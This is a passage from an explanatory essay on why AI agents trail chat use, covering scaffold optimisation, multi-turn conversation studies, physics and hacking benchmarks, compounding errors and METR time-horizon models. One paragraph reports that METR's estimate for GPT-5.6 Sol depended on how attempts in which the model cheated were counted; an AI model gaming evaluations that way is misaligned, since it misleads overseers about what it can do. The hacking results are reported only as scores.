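| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

With either designer, the gains shrink but don't vanish as the working model gets stronger. Huang and colleagues ran each search only once. They call the scaffolds transferable, but they seem to have redesigned the scaffold for each model, so these numbers don't measure how well a finished scaffold works with a different model. Much of the improvement also came from adding tools for searching and reading the web, which the starting scaffold lacked. Even a very strong model would need such tools to get information from the web.

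The best designer, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 46.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, just below the 47.5 reached by scaffolds that people had built for each type of work. Better models seem to write better scaffolds. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) compared five leading models as designers and found that the choice of model mattered more on average than whether the model used its maker's coding scaffold or a shared one.

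### Gains for models that are already strong

*TransHarness* is designed to avoid breaking what already works. The system compares a successful and a failed run of the same task, then writes advice with a condition for when to show it. It drops advice that would appear in nearly every run or that depends on the original task's solution. In one case, the draft advice was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. A reviewing step changed this to fixing only failures caused by the agent's own edit, because in a good run the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone.

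Xia and colleagues collected the advice on SWE-bench Pro tasks and tested it on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It raised scores in all 12 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in DeepSeek's own scaffold, improved from 89.9% to 95.5% on Terminal-Bench with the advice. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's 89.9% with Terminus 2, but Xia and colleagues didn't try the method on GPT-6 Astra, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

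They also ran the *Meta-Harness* search on the SWE-bench Pro tasks for the same DeepSeek model in mini-SWE-agent. The resulting scaffold lowered the model's DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 69.0%. It gained 12.7 points on tasks the model had failed before but lost 16.8 on tasks it had solved. *TransHarness* gained about as much, 13.0 points, and lost only 9.7. Some of these changes are due to chance. Still, *TransHarness* did better almost entirely because it lost less on tasks the model had already solved, as the formula would suggest for a model that already solves most of its tasks.

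A scaffold may raise a model's score without letting it solve anything new. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave models up to 128 attempts at each task, to separate tasks that a model rarely solves from those it never solves. On HotpotQA, an optimised scaffold let the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion-parameter version in single attempts. But on the hard questions, the small model solved 70.7% at least once with the original scaffold and at most 73.2% with an optimised one, while the larger model solved 78.0% with the original. Optimising the scaffold mostly helped the small model succeed more often on questions it could already solve.

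There were exceptions when the original scaffold failed to retrieve information the model needed. One question required the model to find a page about George Litto, the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold's second search restated the question, so the model never saw the page in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold searched for the name found in the first search, and the same model answered correctly 122 times.

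## How far agents trail single-turn use

People rarely give a chatbot and an agent the same task, so it is hard to tell how much worse a model does when it works over many steps. The closest thing to a matched test is a study of conversation, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the same information either all at once or a piece at a time.

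### The same request in one message or several

Laban and colleagues took 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model originally receives all of this in one message. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions in separate messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that some of them melt.

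GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model being tested answered correctly or no pieces were left to reveal. The model could therefore make several attempts and needed only one to be correct.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each request in each format. Every model did worse on every kind of task when the pieces came separately, with an average relative loss of 39%. Rewording explains little of this. When the pieces arrived together as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original score. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study:

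| Task | Original request | Pieces in one message | Pieces in separate messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In a smaller test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request across just two messages made the models much less reliable.

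Repeating the whole request at the end recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when given the original request and 59.1% when given it in separate pieces. Adding a final message that restated every piece raised the score to 76.6%, so about half the loss remained even though the model had just read everything it needed. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

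### Ability and reliability

Laban and colleagues also used the ten runs of each request to separate what a model can do from how consistently it does it. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th-percentile score, which is close to its best run, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

When the pieces of a request came separately, the models could usually still do the task, but much less dependably. Their aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs of the same request averaged about 50 points.

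This split depends partly on how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. On those, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough to bring the 10th percentile to 0. A model that drops from ten successes to five therefore has the same aptitude, but its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. Almost any moderate drop in success rate would look like a loss of reliability by these measures.

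The distinction still matters in practice, because starting again can help a model that sometimes succeeds. Laban's team recommends asking the model to summarise all the requests so far, then starting a new chat with that summary. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in ten models that could look up documents. Their unreliability rose by 5 to 8 points when the question came in pieces, but their best runs stayed about as good.

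### Repeats on newer models

In early 2026, Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10–20%.

Two other groups repeated the test and got different results. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used all six tasks and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used only the four pass-or-fail tasks. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% on them when given complete requests and 48.5% when the requests came in separate pieces, a larger drop than GPT-4o-mini's in the same study.

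The choice of tasks explains some of this difference. Models score badly on captions and summaries even with a complete request, so they have fewer points to lose there. The setup also matters. GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the original study but only 19 in the repeat by Li and colleagues, who limited answers to 1,000 tokens and set the randomness of the output to its minimum. Comparing models within a study is therefore safer than comparing them between studies. Within studies, newer models did somewhat better in two of the three repeats, but the problem remained in all three. None of the three included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

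Liu and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the communication between the user and the model, because no model could recover what an incomplete message leaves out. This is a good explanation for a wrong answer halfway through the conversation, but a poor one for a wrong answer at the end. By then the user has supplied every piece, and models do nearly as well as normal when they see the same pieces in one message.

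They used a second model call to rewrite the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. This fairly simple addition to the scaffold recovered over half of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training five models on their own single-turn behaviour closed much of the gap, which suggests that the weakness isn't built into language models.

### From conversations to autonomous work

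These are all tests of conversation. An agent usually gets its whole task at the start, so it has less need to guess what the user will say next. Like the models in these conversations, it has a growing record of its own earlier attempts, but the 39% does not measure how far agents trail chatbots.

*ChainWorld* (2026) found the opposite effect in autonomous work. It built longer jobs by joining tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a desktop computer. Agents received either the full list of tasks at the start or one task at a time, with the same limit on total steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi 2.5 all finished more of the jobs when the tasks came one at a time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

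The likely reason is that each message in *ChainWorld* contained a complete task, whereas Laban and colleagues split one task into fragments. Incomplete requests seem to hurt performance more than additional messages do. The two *ChainWorld* setups also differed in how flexibly agents could use their steps, which may explain some of the result. No agent finished more than 31% of the jobs in either setup.

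*ToolTurns* (2026) tested models that use tools during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. This small drop may overstate the effect of conversation, because the grader couldn't see tool results from earlier turns and may have rejected some answers that correctly reused them.

### Physics problems and physics projects

Two recent benchmarks tested the same models in the same scaffolds on very different kinds of physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) gives agents projects that physicists created from their own past research.

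| | *TheoPhysEval* | *FrontierPhysics* |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 calculations | 56 research projects |
| What the agent hands in | A definite answer | Results and a full paper |
| Human time | About a day or less for a leading expert | Over 140 hours on average |
| Time limit for the agent | 8 hours for most problems | 10 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 98% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 92% | 27.4% |

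The calculations can be stated as short, well-defined questions, but the agents took many steps to answer them, searching the literature and writing and running programs. GPT-6 Astra processed about 750,000 tokens per problem, at an average cost of under $3. One problem required finding a paper about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions, and solving them numerically while avoiding problems at the end points. That problem took one of the paper's own authors about a day. An agent can work alone through many steps and be right nearly every time, at least when the question has a definite answer.

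Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on the full set, so a difference of a few problems means little. They also had to correct some of the human solutions after the experts found subtle errors in their own work. Before these corrections, several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers had been counted as wrong. The one problem it did miss gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and solving it requires reading the question rather loosely.

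*FrontierPhysics* leaves much more for the agent to decide. The agent gets the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start of a project, without a method. It must review the literature, plan the research, carry it out and write a paper. An attempt passes only if its numerical results are right and the paper meets every essential requirement on a checklist written by the physicist who did the original work. Opus 5.5 got the numbers right in 45.8% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 39.3%. Many of those attempts still failed because of problems with the paper or with how the agent did the research.

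The physicists read all 168 runs that GPT-6 Astra made at a slightly lower reasoning setting. Of the 143 that failed, 48% lacked rigour, 34% showed poor scientific judgement, 27% made weak use of the literature and 26% did not follow instructions. A run could have more than one fault. Outright mistakes in physics were less common. In a typical case of poor rigour, the agent checked its result with a method that depended on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the error. In other runs, it kept adjusting the wrong setting to fix a problem.

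Chandra and colleagues describe a similar weakness. A good researcher who finds a problem too hard looks for an easier one that is still interesting, but in their experience current agents are bad at changing direction like this. They didn't measure it, and they say other researchers may have had different experiences.

### Software, computer use and hacking

Agents now do extremely well on software tasks with precise instructions. On the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of all tasks and 98.0% of the 51 hardest. In 141 of the original 731 tasks, the main fault was that the hidden tests required something missing from the instructions. As part of the repair, Dan and colleagues either added the missing requirement or dropped the task. Much everyday programming starts from a vaguer request, and agents would probably do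 worse with one.

Agents are less dependable at operating ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

In hacking, agents have done better on isolated tasks than on complete attacks, though they are improving quickly at both. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of isolated expert-level tasks. AISI also tested it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

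Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on tests that require a full attack from start to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol had averaged 27% on the full attacks. Comparing Astra's two results exaggerates the effect of length, because an isolated challenge counted as solved after a single success, while the 59% is an average over all attempts. Irregular also had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and none of the hardest group.

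### Are agents worse, or are their tasks harder?

Much of the apparent gap may come from comparing unlike tasks. People judge a chatbot on questions it can answer in a minute, and an agent on work that might take a person days. A chatbot would look far less impressive if asked to write a complete physics paper in one reply.

A model often does better as an agent than in a single turn when it gets the same complete task. GPT-4 Turbo fixed nearly seven times as many bugs in SWE-bench Lite with SWE-agent as it did in a single turn. The early exceptions, such as AutoGPT's poor results on GAIA, involved models and scaffolds that are long out of date.

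Agents also face stricter scoring. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the network attack, but only the three complete runs counted as successes. In *ChainWorld*, agents completed a larger share of the individual tasks than of the whole jobs. The first generation of agents had the same problem. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which GPT-4 produced a travel plan that met every requirement only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual requirements far more often. Someone chatting with the model could have kept the good parts of the plan and asked it to fix the rest.

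Faulty grading can also make agents look worse than they are. Longer tasks give test writers more chances to leave out a requirement or reject a valid solution. The physicists who checked GPT-6 Astra's runs in *FrontierPhysics* found that nine of its failures were grading errors. Correcting them raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%, but about four in five attempts still failed.

Some of the gap remains when the task stays the same. Models still do worse on a request that arrives in pieces than on the same request in one message, by roughly 14 to 43 points in the 2026 repeats by Li and Liu and their colleagues. The 2025 web agents are a closer match to autonomous work, and they failed far more often when the same tasks came inside a long history. In both cases, the model had everything it needed by the end, but the earlier material made it less likely to succeed. The best models of late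 2026 may handle this better, but these tests didn't include them.

The low scores on physics projects show that agents still fail at most open-ended research of this kind, but not that the same models would do better in a chat. To find that out, someone would have to compare the agents' results with those of physicists working through the same projects in conversation with the models.

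## How errors build up over many steps

A model that answers 99% of single questions correctly looks excellent in a chat. But if an agent using that model has to get a hundred steps right, each with the same 99% accuracy, it will complete the task only 37% of the time. Real agents can do worse, because their mistakes lead to more mistakes, or better, because they notice and fix some of them.

### A simple model

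Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is pⁿ. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, set this equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

pⁿ = 0.5

n × ln(p) = ln(0.5)

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Putting 0.8 in place of 0.5 gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time.

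| Accuracy per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

People have drawn opposite lessons from this formula. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that a model writes one token after another.) Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula makes small improvements very valuable. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point on a test of short questions, but it lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long.

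The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. If steps get harder as the run goes on, the agent will do worse than pⁿ. For example, if the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing without error drops from 69 to about 37.

It also assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If the agent catches and fixes a fraction r of its mistakes, the chance that a step ruins the task falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that is 99% accurate and fixes nine mistakes in ten can therefore go 693 steps, as many as one that is 99.9% accurate and fixes none. The agent in the Django example fixed a mistake after rerunning its script. Some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, cannot be fixed.

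### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the user names "apple" (12) and then "river" (−30), the correct answers are 12 and then −18.

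The first test used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer directly without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Larger models got through more turns without a mistake, although the smaller ones already had all the information they needed.

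One wrong total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, so the models were getting worse at individual steps.

Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer (context rot) or because the models were reacting to their earlier mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, only the length of the conversation could have lowered accuracy. Since the length stayed the same as the share of wrong answers rose, any further drop had to come from the errors.

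Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history. Greater size therefore mostly solved the problem of length, at least up to that point, but not self-conditioning.

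A likely cause is that training teaches models to continue a text in the most probable way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is quite probable. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, so developers wouldn't want to remove it entirely.

### What reasoning fixes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models asked to think step by step still did worse when their history contained errors. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result.

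Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training weakens a model's tendency to continue the text plausibly. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started each turn more or less afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Ignoring earlier answers works well when they are only numbers in a conversation, but an agent's mistakes also change things outside the conversation. If the agent has edited the wrong file, reasoning afresh may prevent another bad edit, but it won't undo the first.

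Other remedies helped less or had a narrower use. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled their context windows sooner, and their performance then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Removing all but the most recent turns from the context worked much better, because the model then saw fewer of its mistakes. But this task is unusual in that the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

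Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave each model increasingly long lists of words to add up at once, and recorded the longest list it totaled correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than about six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

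Any agent with a shell could do these sums perfectly with a few lines of Python. The experiment is useful because it isolates one cause of failure, but it can't show how often that cause matters in real work. To estimate this, Sinha and colleagues read another team's notes on failed agent runs. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. The percentages are rough because it is often hard to tell which step of such a run was the first mistake.

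### Recovering from a first mistake

An agent can often try again after a mistake, because it can see an error message or a failed test. But in 2024, SWE-agent's edits were much less likely to succeed once a first attempt had failed. Some of that drop is probably selection, since difficult edits are more likely both to fail at first and to keep failing.

The error message doesn't always help, as with the small local model that kept repeating one failing directory command. Stronger models make subtler mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, checked a physics result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption as the result itself. Such an agent can recover from a crash fairly easily, but it has a harder time recovering from a wrong number that looks plausible.

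To compare how well agents and people generally recover from mistakes, researchers have looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success should fall as the simple model predicts if mistakes accumulate, and more slowly if agents often recover from them. Most of this work uses METR's data.

### METR's time horizons

METR estimates an agent's time horizon, which measures task length by human working time, in four steps:

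1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it released in January 2026 has 228 of them, from one-second questions to projects of more than 20 hours.
2. Professionals with relevant experience attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an estimate.
3. The agent tries each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
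4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

As METR (2026) explains, the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time. For a task that takes a person time t, it can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the success probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

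METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. METR has in mind long tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

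### The half-life account

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed an explanation for why an agent can do an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, even if the second is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same however far it has got. This is essentially the simple model with minutes in place of steps.

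Radioactive atoms behave like this, and so an agent would have a half-life, equal to its 50% time horizon. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance with Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of completing both. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. With a half-life of T:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/T)

It follows that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's first data fitted this prediction reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15.

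Ord noticed that people did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% as the expected rate, but his squaring rule gives 0.4%.) He thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the result might also have come from combining people of different abilities.

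### Testing the half-life on newer models

The prediction looks much worse for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon is about 12 hours, so by Ord's formula its 80% horizon should be about 3.9 hours, but METR estimates about 70 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for this and five other models, with 95% confidence intervals. The third column here applies Ord's formula to the second.

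| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by half-life | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4) | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6) | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8) | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
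| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) | 5.6 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |

All six models fall short of the prediction, but the intervals are too wide for any one model to show that the formula is wrong. If the true half-life of Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, at the bottom of its range, the predicted 80% horizon would be about 100 minutes, which fits METR's estimate. The six results aren't independent, because the models attempted the same tasks, but it would still be odd for a correct formula to miss in the same direction every time.

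Some of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. METR reads both horizons off the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so an improvement on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) warns. Agents also occasionally fail very easy tasks. The curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

METR tested how much failures on short tasks affect its estimates by recalculating them as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. A 9-hour half-life predicts an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so the change closed most of the gap between the prediction and the estimate. But the model did fail some of those short tasks, and a half-life of many hours predicts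 almost no such failures.

### A hazard rate that falls

The main reply to Ord came from Gus Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. Medical researchers use this curve to study survival, because it allows the risk of death to change with age. In terms of the 50% horizon T, it is:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life formula. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

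Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard rate overall, but it did not fall any faster over the course of a task. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

A κ of 0.6 would put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 110 minutes, well inside METR's interval. The human κ of 0.37 also fits Ord's earlier puzzle. It predicts 22% success on a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, close to what people achieved on the 12-hour tasks. An agent with the same 50% horizon and a κ of 0.6 would succeed only 9% of the time on such a task, but it would be more reliable than people on very short tasks.

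Hamilton takes the lower human κ as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. That is plausible, but the data can't establish it. His Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well overall, each fitting better for seven models. The curves differ mostly for very short and very long tasks. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. To measure a 99% horizon, METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. We therefore don't know how long a task an agent can do when the work has to be right nearly every time.

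### Tasks that always fail

The hazard rate can also appear to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents never correct their errors. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time on half of all tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. At 69 steps, it completes 48% of the tasks, about the same as with a constant 99%. At 200 steps, it completes 41%, compared with 13% at a constant 99%. By then it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so almost all the runs still on track are on easy tasks, where errors are rarer. Ord raised this possibility in his first paper.

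METR's data contain a lot of this kind of variation. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, in the middle of that range. If every attempt had been a coin flip, with six attempts at each task, only about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result every time, instead of about two-thirds.

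So random slips can't explain most of GPT-5's failures at this length. On the tasks it always failed, it presumably lacked some knowledge or skill, or the task had a flaw. Longer tasks would still fail more often, because they are more likely to contain at least one step the agent can't do. The formula pⁿ can also describe this, if p is the share of steps the agent can do, so the success rate across a set of tasks would look the same as if the agent had been making random slips.

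Retries, checks and a cleaner context can help with random errors, but an agent that fails at a task every time needs a new tool, more information or a better model.

METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, because of problems such as poor perception. A task that takes a human an hour therefore gives an agent more chances to fail in some fields than in others.

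### Horizons beyond 16 hours

Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR had human times for just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Even below 16 hours, a few tasks can change the result a lot. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR has made public, mostly because the model did so well on five of them. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

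METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20, 2026. It includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. The update also has more open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue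 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

The rate of progress is easier to measure than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people typically differ.

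### Task length in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, they succeeded on 35%, up from 13%.

These figures allow another rough test of the half-life model. The second group of tasks is twice as long, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. For the March figures, the predicted rate is 5% and the actual rate was 13%. Success in real research work therefore also falls more slowly than it would if small mistakes accumulated at a steady rate.

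But the horizons themselves are far shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts them at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, at 80% success. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike much of a company's work.

OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. That 54-point range is far larger than the 11-point drop between the two task-length groups.

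## What people supply in a chat

Mistakes are less likely to build up in a chat because the user reads each answer before making the next request. A user who spots a wrong figure can point it out or ignore it, so the model rarely bases many more steps on it. People hardly notice this checking because it is so routine, and they tend to credit the model for the result.

### One task done both ways

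Suppose the secretary of a tennis club wants to win back members whose subscriptions have run out. In a chat, she asks for a reminder email, and after three drafts she has one she likes. With an agent, she connects her email account and the membership list, then types "Get our lapsed members to renew." The agent has to do everything in the last column itself.

| Work | What she does in a chat | What the agent must do alone |
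|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suitable task | Asks only for the wording and looks up the names herself | Handle the whole job, including working out who has lapsed |
| Giving background | Mentions that the club has just raised its fees | Realise that fees matter, then find the new ones or ask |
| Rejecting a bad answer | Discards a first draft that sounds like a debt collector | Notice the tone before sending anything |
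| Asking again | Requests a friendlier version | Decide that another draft is worth the cost |
| Correcting course | Points out that the second draft offers a discount the club doesn't have | Check the offer against the club's rules |
| Deciding when it is good enough | Reads the third draft, leaves out a member who has died, and sends it | Decide what to send, and to whom |

The secretary could use only one of the three drafts but would probably still say the chatbot did a good job. An agent running the same model could have sent the first draft to eighty people.

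By 2024, people who tried to build agents were saying that much of a chatbot's usefulness came from the user's feedback and repeated requests. Extra model calls could do some of the checking instead, but the cost could quickly become too high. Some wondered why companies didn't offer something in between, with the agent proposing each step and a person approving or correcting it. Others explained the lack of agents more simply, saying the models weren't smart enough and made many mistakes. These were impressions, but there is now data on how much chat users do.

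### How often users step in

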